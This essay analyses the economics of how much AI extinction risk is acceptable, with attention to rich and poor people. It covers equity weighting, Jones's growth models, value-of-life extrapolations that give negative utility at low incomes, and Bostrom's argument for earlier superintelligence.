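If one unit of consumption is worth about $40,000, a year of the five lives is worth $299,000 unweighted, $832,000 at the rich reference and $83,000 at the poor one. A campaigner for caution could therefore truthfully say that equity weighting nearly triples the cost of extinction, using the rich reference, while an AI company could use the poor one to say that it cuts the cost by 72%. Neither claim has any bearing on whether to go ahead, because changing the reference multiplies the weighted gains and losses by the same factor.

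Even with the rich person's income as the reference, weighting raises the loss by a factor of only 2.8, compared with nearly 8 for carbon. Part of the reason is that η is 1 here and 1.4 in the American guidance. Raising it to 1.4 while keeping the same money values for the lives brings the factor to 5.8. The factors also differ because carbon does most of its harm in poorer countries, where the weights are high, while extinction kills everyone. In unweighted money, 80% of the loss in this example is the rich person's life, which has a weight of 1. The eightfold figure from climate policy therefore does not apply to AI.

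An analyst of AI risk could easily make the mistake of weighting only one side, because economists usually forecast AI's benefits as additions to GDP, which counts every dollar equally. Suppose an analyst compares an equity-weighted loss from extinction with an unweighted forecast of growth. The acceptable risk is then 0.048% at the rich reference income and 0.48% at the poor one, regardless of who receives the gains. Each figure is correct only if all the gains go to people with the reference income.

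If AI raised everyone's consumption by the same percentage, the rich person would get 71% of the gain and the correct figure would be 0.17%. The mixed calculation would be too cautious by a factor of about 3.6 at the rich reference and too permissive by a factor of about 2.8 at the poor one.

### What a published estimate would have to disclose

The simplest way to avoid confusion over the reference income is to publish the acceptable risk instead of a dollar cost. The acceptable risk is a ratio of losses to gains, so the reference income cancels out. An analyst who publishes a dollar cost, perhaps for others to use in their own calculations, needs to state the reference income and warn readers to weight the benefits of AI on the same basis.

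Readers also need to know who receives the gains, because this changes the weighted answer tenfold in the example. A forecast of total growth doesn't include this information, and it is hard to work out. Cordes notes that when a regulation makes producers cut emissions, some of the cost may pass to workers through lower wages and to customers through higher prices. The gains from AI could spread in the same way, so the country where an AI company is based may not benefit most.

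The results also depend on the size of the groups whose consumption is averaged. Anthoff and colleagues found that carbon estimates could more than double when they added up damage by country instead of by region, and Prest and colleagues expect a further increase from weighting within countries. The poorest people have the largest weights, which are lost when their consumption is averaged with that of others. Using smaller groups changes the value of the gains much more than the value of the lives. If two of the four poor people in the example consume 0.05 each and the other two consume 0.15, their average is still 0.1, and the total utility lost in extinction falls by only about 3%. But the weighted value of the gain, if the four share it equally, rises by a third, which raises the acceptable risk from 0.48% to 0.66%.

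The result also depends on whose gains and losses count. Prest and colleagues observe that an American analyst can ignore foreigners, count their dollars equally or give them equity weights. Moving from the first option to the second can change the social cost of carbon about as much as moving from the second to the third. In the example, if the rich person's government counted only its own citizen, and that citizen received the whole gain, it would accept a risk of 0.167%. This is higher than either global figure because it leaves out the other four deaths.

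Cordes suggests a compromise in which benefits to foreigners count, but less than benefits to Americans, since Americans would probably pay less than a dollar to give someone abroad a dollar's worth of environmental benefit. This would put the weight on poorer foreigners below one, whereas equity weighting puts it well above one. Both approaches could be called "global analysis", so a reader can't tell from the label alone which one was used.

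Finally, the estimate needs to state η, any separate η for inequality over time, and the unweighted result that Cordes asked for. For the two-group example, a full statement might read: "Counting all five people equally, with η = 1 and weights on both gains and deaths, the acceptable risk is 0.048% if the rich person receives the whole gain and 0.48% if the poor share it. Without weights it is 0.134% in both cases."

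## Jones's model of growth against extinction, for rich and poor

The AI project in the two-group example adds only 0.01 to total consumption. Advanced AI might multiply incomes, and equity weights are unreliable for gains that large. Stanford economist Charles Jones avoids this problem in *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) by comparing utilities directly. His model gives the risk of extinction that a planner should accept in exchange for much faster growth.

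Jones also remarks that people in the poorest countries would be more willing to take this gamble than people in rich ones. If that is right, a cautious global policy on AI might suit Americans but greatly harm poorer people. The model supports Jones's remark, but only for poor people who share in the gains.

### When to stop

Suppose that each year of running an advanced AI raises everyone's consumption at a rate g but also carries a probability δ of killing everyone. After T years, a person who began with consumption c₀ has c₀e^(gT), and humanity has survived with probability e^(−δT). The planner chooses T. Jones simplifies the timing by assuming that all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and that the survivors then consume the same amount forever. The planner therefore maximizes

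e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

where u is utility, with death again at 0. Running the AI a little longer adds g × c × u′(c) to utility through growth and takes away δ × u(c) through risk. The planner should stop when these are equal, which gives

u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g / δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The discount rate and the population size drop out.

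Jones values a year of life for the average American at 6 years of consumption. If AI raises growth to 10% and carries a 1% annual risk of extinction, another year of AI costs the average American 6% of a year's consumption (1% of 6) and brings a gain of 10%, so the AI is worth running. If the annual risk is 2%, the cost is 12%, and the planner should never switch it on.

As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption, so even a planner who starts the AI will eventually want to stop it. With 10% growth and a 1% annual risk of extinction, the planner will want to stop once a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption. With logarithmic utility, a year of life is worth 6 + ln(c) years of consumption, where c is consumption relative to today's American average, so consumption has to rise 55-fold from that average. That takes 40 years, during which the total risk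 of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three.

With η = 2, the value is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 once consumption has risen by 57%. The planner stops after four and a half years and accepts a total risk of 4%. With η = 3, the planner stops after less than two and a half years and accepts a total risk of 2%. If the annual risk is 2%, the planner accepts no risk at any of these values of η.

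These numbers illustrate the model and are not estimates of how dangerous AI is. Jones calls the annual risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up", and growth of 10% is five times the American average over the past 150 years. The one-in-three result is very sensitive to the assumed annual risk. A planner with logarithmic utility would run the AI for 40 years if that risk were 1%, but would not run it at all if it were 2%.

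### The ceiling on utility

Jones's utility function for η above 1 is

u(c) = ū + c^(1−η) / (1−η)

The last term is negative and shrinks towards zero as consumption grows, so utility is bounded: it can approach ū but never exceed it. At η = 2 the upper limit is 7, and the average American is already at 6. The wealth AI could create would therefore raise that person's utility by at most a sixth, while extinction would reduce it to zero. Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, which is why it justifies much bigger gambles.

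A second version of the model has more realistic timing. The AI either kills everyone when the planner switches it on or never does, in which case consumption grows year by year. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the acceptable risk in each case.

| η | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
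|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Infinite consumption, an extreme version of what some people call the singularity, is hardly better than 10% growth at η = 2 or 3. The 7.1% is easy to check by hand. If consumption would otherwise stay constant, jumping from a utility of 6 to the ceiling of 7 would justify a risk of one in seven, or 14%. But ordinary growth of 2% would deliver about half of that benefit anyway, after discounting, so the acceptable risk is half as large.

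With exactly logarithmic utility, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this "unappealing" and treats it as a reason to prefer η above 1. That seems right, but it doesn't establish how far above 1 η should be. At η = 1.4, the value in the 2023 US guidance, Jones's formula gives an acceptable risk of about 12% for 10% growth. That is a third of the near-logarithmic figure and two and a half times the figure for η = 2. All three values of η lie within or close to the range that economists commonly estimate.

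### Longer lives

The last two columns of the table look very different from the others. An AI that could raise growth to 10% might also cure cancer and heart disease, so Jones considers a case in which it cuts the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5%, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. At η = 2, the acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29%. Jones describes extra years of life as "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, and the ceiling on utility doesn't make them less valuable.

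This benefit doesn't depend on income either. Suppose consumption never changes and AI affects only health. In Jones's calibration, the future loses 2% of its value a year without AI, half from discounting and half from deaths. Halving the death rate reduces this to 1.5%, which makes the future a third more valuable. The acceptable risk is then 25% at any income, because utility cancels out of the calculation. A poor country that received AI's medicines but none of its income would still have good reason to accept some risk of extinction, though it might not receive the medicines.

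Whether caring more about the future raises or lowers the acceptable extinction risk depends on whether AI prolongs lives. In the case of infinite consumption with η = 2, Jones lowers the discount rate by about 1.5 percentage points. If death rates stay the same, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction destroys a more valuable future. If the death rate halves, the acceptable risk rises to 91%.

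The 91% comes almost entirely from the choice of discount rates. The planner discounts the future by 0.55% a year without AI and by 0.05% with it, and so values the future with AI about eleven times as much. The result looks more like a reason to be wary of discount rates near zero than a sensible limit on risk.

### Who would take the gamble

Jones remarks briefly in the paper that the marginal utility of consumption is high in the poorest countries and among low-income Americans, so people in both groups would be more willing to risk their lives for a much higher standard of living. *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, quotes Jones using an extra thousand dollars as an example. The article adds that poorer nations could become more tolerant of the risk if AI greatly raised their living standards.

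That "if" is doing most of the work, as the two-group example shows. The rich person consumes $40,000 a year and has a utility of 6. Each poor person consumes $4,000 and has a utility of 3.70. If AI multiplies a person's consumption by m, logarithmic utility rises by ln(m), and the highest one-off risk of death that the person would accept in return is

ln(m) / (u + ln(m))

where u is the person's utility today.

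| Change in the person's own consumption | Risk the rich person accepts | Risk a poor person accepts |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0% | 0% |
| $1,000 more a year | 0.4% | 5.7% |
| Doubles | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| Rises tenfold | 27.7% | 38.4% |

In the case Jones describes, the poor person accepts about fourteen times as much risk as the rich person for the same number of dollars. This is mostly due to diminishing marginal utility, since the extra $1,000 adds nine times as much to the poor person's utility.

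A tenfold rise in consumption for both, by contrast, adds 2.30 to each person's utility, so marginal utility explains none of the gap between their acceptable risks of 27.7% and 38.4%. The poor person accepts more risk only because, in the model, they have less to lose. For the same reason, the acceptable risk would be 52% for someone on a fiftieth of American consumption, roughly where Jones places the least developed countries. These higher figures are only as credible as the assumption that poor people's lives are worth less to them.

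The stopping rule also depends on income. At 10% growth and an annual risk of 2%, the planner should never switch the AI on for people at the American average. For the poor person in the example, a year of life is worth 3.7 years of consumption, so the 2% risk from another year of AI is equivalent to losing 7.4% of consumption, while growth adds 10%. For a world of such people, the planner would run the AI for 13 years, until they consumed about $14,700, and would accept a total risk of 23%.

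All of this assumes that growth reaches the poor. Someone whose consumption stays the same accepts no risk, however poor they are, because the model gives them nothing in return. If a rich person's consumption rises tenfold, a poor person's must roughly quadruple for them to be as willing to gamble as the rich person. If it rises by less, the poor person is more cautious, and Jones's remark is false.

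Suppose the actual risk is 10%. If AI raises everyone's consumption tenfold, all five people in the example want to go ahead. If only the rich person gains, that person still wants to go ahead, but the four poor people want to stop. Each poor person would change their mind for a raise of about $2,000 a year, which comes to about $8,100 for all four. That is little more than 2% of the rich person's $360,000 gain, so compensation could resolve the disagreement if there were a way to make the rich person pay.

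Jones notes the gap in slides for a talk at the International Monetary Fund, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025). In discussing jobs, he points out that a world transformed by AI would have an enormous amount to redistribute. He then asks, "what about developing economies?" but does not answer the question in the slides.

### Bounded utility at low incomes

A ceiling on utility makes rich people cautious because they are close to it. Poor people are far below it, so raising η can make them more willing to gamble. At η = 1.5 the ceiling is 8. The rich person has a utility of 6, and a tenfold rise in consumption takes them to 7.4, which justifies a risk of 19%. The poor person has a utility of about 1.7, and a tenfold rise takes them to 6, which justifies a risk of 72%. With logarithmic utility the figures were 27.7% and 38.4%, so the higher η lowers the rich person's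 acceptable risk and nearly doubles the poor person's.

The 72% should not be taken at face value, because it implies that a year of the poor person's life is worth only about half a year of their consumption. Jones cites the economist Sherwin Rosen's point that a year of life may have to be worth at least a full year of consumption, because you can't consume anything unless you are alive. At η = 2 the poor person's utility falls below zero, and the formula no longer gives a sensible answer.

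The model's headline figures of 2% to 5% therefore apply to people as rich as Americans. The claim that bounded utility calls for caution about AI doesn't carry over to poorer people who would share the gains. The model's results for them depend heavily on a utility function that Jones fitted to American data.

### Paying for safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that somebody will build advanced AI and calculates how much to spend on making it safer. The model again has a single representative person, who faces a 1% risk of extinction over the next ten years. Spending can remove up to half of that risk. In this model, the person should spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year, even if the calculation gives no weight to future generations.

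Jones then varied the assumptions across 10 million simulations. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. In Jones's model, some spending is worthwhile if the effectiveness of spending multiplied by the value of the lives at risk exceeds 1. In the main case, the product is about 3.

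Those numbers assume American incomes and the American VSL of $10 million. If everyone consumed a tenth as much and safety research cost the same, the same share of income would buy a tenth as much research. With logarithmic utility, a year of life would also be worth 3.7 years of consumption instead of 6. The product would fall from 3 to about 0.2, and the best amount to spend would be zero. If a poor country spent nothing on AI safety, that would not show that its people didn't mind the risk.

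### A much lower estimate

*The Economics of p(doom)*, by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, models a planner who is far more cautious than Jones's. With η = 1.5, growth of 30% a year and a discount rate of 3%, this planner accepts at most a 0.28% immediate risk of extinction. With logarithmic utility and the same growth and discount rates, the maximum is 45%. Utility has a ceiling when η = 1.5, which would be expected to lower the acceptable risk, but the size of the drop needs explaining.

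The explanation is that they value life differently. Jones adjusts the utility function at each η so that a year of an average American's life is always worth six years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner instead choose a level of consumption at which living is no better than being dead. Their published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. At η = 1.5, this already puts everyone within half a percent of the maximum possible utility, so AI can add almost nothing.

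It also makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption. On Jones's figures for American consumption and remaining years of life, that would mean a VSL of nearly $700 million, about seventy times what US policymakers use. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption instead, the same growth and discount rates give an acceptable risk of about 16%, which is well above 0.28% and more believable for people on American incomes.

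Growiec and Prettner consider inequality in their theory but leave inequality aversion out of their calculations. Their general welfare function can give extra weight to the people who consume least, and they warn that many people could do badly even under an AI that cared about human welfare in general.

### When stopping is not safe

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) challenge the idea that a society has to choose between growth and survival. Jones's planner can avoid extinction by leaving the AI switched off, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that dangerous technologies already exist, so stopping growth also has risks.

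Suppose the world faces a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year at its current stage of technology, and it will take 100 years to reach a safer stage. The total risk is then about 9.5%. If technology advances twice as fast, the dangerous period lasts 50 years and the total risk is about 4.9%.

Wealth also helps reduce the risk, according to Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025). They write that "Safety is a luxury" because richer people lose less by giving up a dollar of consumption and have more to live for. In their model, a single planner accepts rising danger while society is poor and later spends heavily to reduce it, so the risk climbs and then falls. The December 2025 version of their paper concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may well be high.

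This doesn't apply straightforwardly to AI. The basic result requires all technologies to speed up together, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner say it doesn't cover speeding up only some of them. It also assumes that the danger comes from living with a technology. If the danger comes from developing it, and each new step carries a fixed risk, stopping reduces the risk but going faster doesn't. Jones's model is much closer to that case, because the AI either kills everyone when it is switched on or never does.

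Still, their argument changes the result for people who gain no income. The zero in the table is for a world that would be perfectly safe without AI. If that world instead faced a 5% risk of extinction from other causes, and a successful AI would remove that risk, even someone who never received a dollar from AI should accept a risk of up to 5% from it. Everyone would benefit from this added safety, however AI's income was distributed, but the wealth effect may not reach everyone. If the income goes mainly to rich countries, their people will want to pay more for safety, while people elsewhere will be no better able to afford it.

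### Firms, labs and households

Models from 2026 have begun to replace the single planner, but they don't distinguish rich countries from poor ones. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). When the market is large enough, the firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. A limit on acceptable risk wouldn't restrain such firms unless somebody enforced it.

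*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) models one lab that divides its computing power between serving customers, making its AI more capable, and making it safer. The numbers are based on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the lab goes at full speed, the risk of catastrophe is 75%. If it does enough safety research first, the risk falls to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. Gan doesn't say whether the lower risk is worth that loss. By the standards of the two-group example it clearly is, because even the person living on a fiftieth of American consumption would refuse a 75% risk in exchange for a tenfold raise.

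*Hedging the Singularity*, most of which AI agents wrote, comes closest to modelling winners and losers separately. In its main example, total consumption rises by 50% but ordinary households' share halves, so they consume 25% less. The paper argues that households who can't insure against such a loss may rationally block AI even when it would benefit society overall. Its human author, Andrew Chen, says this proposition is incorrect as written and holds only if the model leaves out the risk of extinction.

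The households' side of the example doesn't depend on that proposition. People who know that AI will cut their consumption by a quarter have reason to oppose it even if it is perfectly safe. A poor country that lost export income to AI and received nothing in return would have the same reason to oppose it, and its poverty would make the loss harder to bear.

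## What a value of life measured on Americans implies for poorer people's survival

With η = 2, Jones's formula gives the poor person in the two-group example, who lives on $4,000 a year, a utility of −3. Death has a utility of 0, so a planner who believed the formula would conclude that this person would be better off dead, as would the billions of people who live on less.

Jones sets a constant in the utility function so that a year of an average American's life is worth six years of consumption. This causes trouble because the same function then has to apply to everyone else.

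### Where a year of life scores zero

Write c for a person's consumption as a share of the American average. With the constant filled in, Jones's function is

u(c) = 6 − (c^(1−η) − 1) / (η − 1)

The American's utility is 6, and the term after the minus sign is the utility someone loses by living on c instead of $40,000. Utility reaches zero when that loss equals 6, which happens at

c = (1 + 6(η − 1))^(−1/(η − 1))

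For η = 2, the consumption level at which survival has zero value is a seventh of the American level of $40,000, or about $5,700. With logarithmic utility, it is e^(−6) of the American level, which is about a quarter of one percent, or $100.

The World Bank counts 811 million people below the $3-a-day line in 2026, and its *Poverty and Inequality Update* (2025) puts 3.7 billion below the $8.30 line. *Poverty's meteoric rise*, an article by the anti-poverty campaign group ONE, puts the share below $8.30 at 47% of the world's population and 88% of sub-Saharan Africa's.

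| η | Zero line per year | Zero line per day | People below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $99 | $0.27 | Practically nobody |
| 1.4 | $1,900 | $5.10 | More than 811 million |
| 2 | $5,700 | $15.70 | More than 3.7 billion |
| 3 | $11,100 | $30.40 | More than 3.7 billion |

The comparison is rough because Jones's $40,000 comes from national accounts, while the World Bank relies on household surveys, which miss some spending. *Beyond GDP?* (Jones and Klenow 2010), which compares living standards across countries, reports that the main American spending survey captured only 62% of the consumption in the national accounts. Reducing the last three lines to 62% of their values would give about $3.20, $9.70 and $18.80 a day. These are still above the World Bank's thresholds, so the counts in the table would still hold.

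In the two-group example, the poor person's utility turns negative once η passes about 1.73. Above about 1.88, the four poor people's negative utilities outweigh the rich person's utility of 6, and the planner counts the extinction of all five as a gain. Both values of η are within the usual range of estimates. This is awkward for anyone who cites Jones's low figures for acceptable risk, because those figures come from η = 2 and η = 3. At those values, the utility function that makes a planner careful with American lives would also make a global planner count extinction as a gain.

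The zero line also depends on the American value of life. If a year of life were worth three years of consumption instead of six, the line would be about $2,000 even with logarithmic utility.

### Why the negative scores are an error

VSL estimates describe small trades between money and risk, and they fix the height of the utility curve only at American incomes. Finding the height at another income requires adding up the marginal utility of every dollar in between, which is far higher at low incomes. With η = 2, an American whose income fell from $40,000 to $4,000 would lose 9 units of utility, one and a half times the value of being alive at $40,000. Nobody has measured this loss, which follows from assuming that η is the same at every income in that range.

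Poor people do pay to stay alive, which they would not do if their utility were below zero. One study of clean water in rural Kenya implied that families placed a small but positive value on averting a child's death, between $769 and $3,006. Jones and Klenow (2016) cite the study in *Appendix for "Beyond GDP?"* as a check on their own numbers. *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods* (2024), which asked people in very poor communities directly, suggests that VSL in low-income countries may be higher than extrapolations from rich countries imply.

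Adhami, Bils and colleagues (2025), including Jones, met the same problem in *Population and Welfare*, which calculates the value of a year of life in 101 countries since 1960. With η = 2, the 1960 value was negative in 84 of them. Adhami and colleagues treat this as a reason to change the utility function, since such values are hard to reconcile with what people in poorer countries pay for safety. Their logarithmic version does better, valuing a year of life in 2019 at just under two years of consumption in Ethiopia and about five in the United States.

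Placing a low value on a year of life can distort results even when that value stays above zero. In Jones and Klenow's data, life expectancy was about 50 in Malawi and 61 in South Africa. Yet the shortfall against the United States cut measured welfare less in Malawi (32%) than in South Africa (43%), because Malawians were poorer and the formula therefore put little value on the years they missed. Jones and Klenow say this "seems extreme".

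Life-satisfaction surveys can't establish the zero point, where living is no better than dying. They typically ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, and average ratings are lower in poorer countries. But 0 usually means the worst life the respondent can imagine, and someone who answers 3 hasn't said that they would rather be dead. The ratings can help to estimate η, which depends on how fast they rise with income, but finding the zero point requires a question about living and dying.

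Decerf, Sterck and Hoy (2025), in *For Shorter or Poorer*, asked nearly 20,000 people in seven countries to imagine that they had a painless fatal disease and could take a drug that would give them more years but leave them in poverty for the rest of their lives. On average, their answers implied that poverty takes away 71% of the value of a year of life. The figure was 56% in Nigeria, where the poverty line was $950 a year, and 70% to 74% in the United States, where the line was $16,800.

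Jones's function can't reproduce this pattern. With η = 1.4, $950 is about half the consumption level at which a year of life has zero value, so the function implies that a year of Nigerian poverty is worse than a year of being dead. It also implies that an American whose consumption dropped from $40,000 to $16,800 would lose only 17% of the value of a year. People seem to judge poverty by the standards of their own society, which a function of consumption alone leaves out.

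However, most of the survey's respondents were imagining poverty rather than living in it. The median answer was that poverty takes away 95% of a year's value, which is much bleaker than the average answer. Decerf and colleagues also assumed that a year in poverty is never worse than a year dead, so they could not have found a negative score. Their results count against the particular numbers Jones's function gives, but they don't prove that every poor person's life has positive value.

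The usual curve might even overstate how well off people on low incomes are. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, used the growth of VSL to estimate that Americans' lifetime utility may have risen more than fivefold since 1940. A conventional fixed curve gives roughly a doubling, so if their estimate is right, the curve makes the Americans of 1940 look too well off. The estimate is fragile, since an interest rate 4 percentage points higher would turn the rise into a fall of more than half. Still, if one curve can't reliably describe a single country over 80 years, there is little reason to trust it to compare Americans with Malawians.

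### Three meanings of "counts for less"

People who object to these calculations often say that poor people's lives count for less in them. That can mean that poor people pay less for safety, that their survival is assigned less utility, or that their survival matters less morally. These claims are easy to confuse, and the models support them to very different degrees.

Jones's function implies that poor people pay fewer dollars for safety, which matches the evidence. The philosopher John Broome, in *How to value a person's life* (2022), and Courard-Hauri and Lauer, in *Taking "All Men Are Created Equal" Seriously* (2012), both attribute this to money being worth more to poorer people, not to their lives being worth less.

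The function also gives poor people's survival a lower score in utility, but this result comes from an assumption. A person's choices reveal only the ratio of the utility of being alive to the marginal utility of money. In the two-group example, that ratio is 0.37 for a poor person. It could be 3.70 divided by 10, as in Jones's function with logarithmic utility, or 6 divided by 16.2, which would give the poor person's survival the same score as the rich person's. The poor person would make the same small trades between money and safety either way. To choose between the two, the analyst has to decide how well off one person is compared with another. Jones does this by assuming that everyone's utility is the same function of consumption.

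That assumption has some basis, since hunger and untreated illness make life worse, and Broome accepts that some lives contain more well-being than others. But the evidence can't support a precise estimate of the gap, let alone a negative number.

The models do not imply that poor people's survival matters less morally. A planner who adds up utility gives a unit of well-being the same importance whoever has it. A lower score for poor people's survival means that less well-being would be lost if they died. Concluding that their deaths matter less requires the further premise that the importance of saving someone depends only on how much well-being they have ahead of them. Broome rejects that premise and concludes that "Sometimes we ought not to do the best thing". For example, if a health service is short of a life-saving treatment, giving it to people who are otherwise healthy may do more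 good, but it is unfair to refuse the others because their lives are already harder.

Extinction differs from that case because nobody lives in another person's place, but the lower score still raises the acceptable risk. When the rich person takes all the gains in the two-group example, the acceptable risk is 0.048% if a poor person's survival scores 3.70, and 0.033% if it scores 6. The planner therefore accepts a greater risk to everyone's life for the rich person's benefit because the other four people are poor. Someone can accept every equation in the model and still think this is a bad reason to accept more risk.

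### What the repairs do to acceptable risk

Several methods give poor people's survival a more believable score. The table applies them to the small AI project that adds 0.01 to total consumption each year. The rich person's score is 6 throughout.

| Method | Poor person's score | Acceptable risk if the rich person gains | Acceptable risk if the poor gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones's function, η = 1 | 3.70 | 0.048% | 0.48% |
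| Jones's function, η = 1.4 | 2.22 | 0.067% | 1.7% |
| Jones's function, η = 2 | −3 | Any risk | Any risk |
| Separate constant for the poor, η = 1 | 6 | 0.033% | 0.33% |
| Separate constant for the poor, η = 2 | 60 | 0.004% | 0.41% |
| One function with η = 0.83 | 4.09 | 0.045% | 0.30% |
| One function in which η rises with consumption | 2.62 | 0.061% | 0.74% |
| One extra unit of non-consumption well-being for each poor person | 4.70 | 0.040% | 0.40% |
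| Equal value per life-year | 6 | 0.033% | 0.54% |

The earlier calculation with η = 1.4 gave an acceptable risk of 0.58% when the poor gain, because it kept the money values of life from the logarithmic case. Here the function also determines those values, which lowers them and nearly triples the acceptable risk.

An analyst could choose the constant separately for each country to match what its people pay for safety. If VSL rises in proportion to income, a year of life is worth six years of consumption everywhere. With logarithmic utility, a tenfold raise then justifies a 27.7% risk for rich and poor alike. Jones's remark that poor people would gamble more then holds only for equal sums of money. For an extra $1,000 a year, the poor person would accept a 3.6% risk and the rich person a 0.4% risk.

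This works tolerably for η = 1 but goes badly wrong at higher values. With η = 2, the poor person's survival scores 60, ten times the rich person's. If AI then made the poor person as rich as an American, that person's utility would be 69 and the American's would still be 6. The constant was supposed to correct for a bad extrapolation, but it gives two people living on the same amount different utilities because of where they were born.

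The vast majority of countries also have no reliable VSL estimates of their own, as Viscusi and Masterman point out. A constant chosen to match a figure extrapolated from the United States would reintroduce the original problem.

Adhami and colleagues also test a single utility function under which a year of life is worth the same number of years of consumption at every income. If that number is six, η must be 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. Utility is then never negative, but it also has no upper bound, which brings back the nearly unlimited gambles that Jones found unappealing.

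Every utility function with a constant η has at least one of two problems. If η is 1 or more, utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, so life counts as worse than death at some low enough income. If η is below 1, utility rises without limit as consumption grows.

Adhami and colleagues avoid this problem by letting η rise with consumption, from about 0.5 for someone on a tenth of the average American's consumption to 2 for the average American. Combined with Jones's figure of six years of consumption, this gives their utility curve a ceiling of about 6.6. A tenfold rise in consumption would then justify a risk of about 9% for the average American and 56% for the poorer person. The American would still accept only a small risk, and the poorer person would still accept most of the risk they would have accepted without the change.

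Letting η vary is the neatest of the repairs, but little evidence supports it. Adhami and colleagues chose how fast η changes so that, with their own value of life, a year of life would be worth zero at the lowest consumption in their data, Zimbabwe's in 1995. An η of 0.5 also fits poorly with Bergstrom and Dodds's estimate of 1.6 for rural Mexico.

Friendship, family and religion make life worth living at any income, and Jones's constant already includes whatever an average American gets from them. Adding the same amount to the function for everybody would raise the American's score above 6, and the analyst would have to subtract it again to match the American VSL. Including these sources of well-being therefore changes the result only if rich and poor people get different amounts from them.

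Jones and Klenow include one such source, leisure, but it lowers Malawi's measured welfare by about 2%, because people there worked slightly more hours a year than Americans. They acknowledge that they left out altruism within families, which could matter a great deal given how much family size varies. If η = 2, though, the effect would have to be very large, because each poor person would need 3 more units of non-consumption well-being than the rich person, half the value of an American's year, just to bring the value of the poor person's year up to zero.

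**Equal value per life-year.** Broome proposes converting between currencies at a rate that gives equally good lives equal value. The crudest version values a quality-adjusted life-year (a year of life, scaled down for poor health) the same everywhere. In the example, the poor person would pay 0.37 for a year of life and the rich person 6, so a unit of the poor person's money gets a weight of about 16 instead of 10.

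Unlike the rule the Geneva delegates wanted in 1995, Broome's exchange rate raises the value placed on poor people's gains as well as on their deaths. The acceptable risk is therefore 0.54% when the poor receive the gain, compared with 0.033% under the Geneva rule. Courard-Hauri and Lauer likewise start by valuing all lives equally and use differences in VSL to work out what a dollar is worth to each group.

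Equal value per life-year is a reasonable choice for small projects. It needs no estimate of utility far from people's actual incomes, and it respects the trade-offs that poor people make for themselves. Broome calls it a very rough approximation, because one person can be much better off than another in the same state of health. It also can't evaluate a tenfold increase in income without a curve showing how quickly the benefits of extra income diminish.

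Extinction would also prevent future births, and philosophers disagree about how to value lives that never begin. One proposal is to set a critical level, the amount of well-being a life must exceed for adding it to make the world better.

A positive critical level makes the problem worse, although it sounds like a way to correct the zero point. Suppose a planner considers only future people and sets the level at 3 for each year of life. With logarithmic utility, a rich person's year then counts for 3 and a poor person's for 0.70. The acceptable risk rises to 0.17% if the rich person gains and 1.7% if the poor gain. At any level above about 4.2, the planner would prefer that none of the five existed. A positive level also conflicts with a principle that Adhami and colleagues describe as seemingly reasonable: adding a person who values living, without affecting anyone else, does not make the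 world worse.

A negative level would lower the acceptable risk, but it would have to be below −3 to offset the scores at η = 2. The planner would then approve of creating people whose lives really were worse than nothing, to compensate for wrongly scoring other people's lives that way.

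## Bostrom's argument that priority for the worse off favours earlier superintelligence

Jones's model needs a utility score for poor people's survival, and the usual ways of setting that score give badly wrong results at low incomes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, mostly avoids this problem by counting years of life instead of dollars. He concludes that even a high risk of AI killing everyone is often worth taking, and that giving priority to the worse off is a reason to build superintelligence sooner. The second conclusion depends on poor people getting the treatments superintelligence would produce, and Bostrom assumes they would.

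### Surgery instead of roulette

About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom expects that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could cure diseases and reverse ageing if it went well. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Other writers' comparison to Russian roulette leaves out the fact that people will die without superintelligence too.

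The paper takes a person-affecting view, which here means that only the interests of people now alive count. In its simplest calculation, the average person has 40 years left to live. If AI succeeds, everybody keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching the AI at once raises life expectancy if

(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

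so the acceptable risk is 97%. If AI only raised life expectancy from 40 years to 60, it would be 33%, or 67% if each of those years were also twice as good.

In practice there is also the option of waiting. Safety research makes the AI less dangerous, but people die in the meantime. Write m₀ for the annual death rate before AI, m₁ for the rate after a successful launch, and r for the rate at which research reduces the risk. In Bostrom's basic timing model, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

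(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If research cuts the risk of catastrophe by 10% a year, the best time to launch superintelligence under Bostrom's formula is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. After that, another year of delay loses more life through ordinary deaths than it saves through safer AI. This means waiting 9.4 years if the risk starts at 50%, and eight months if it starts at 20%.

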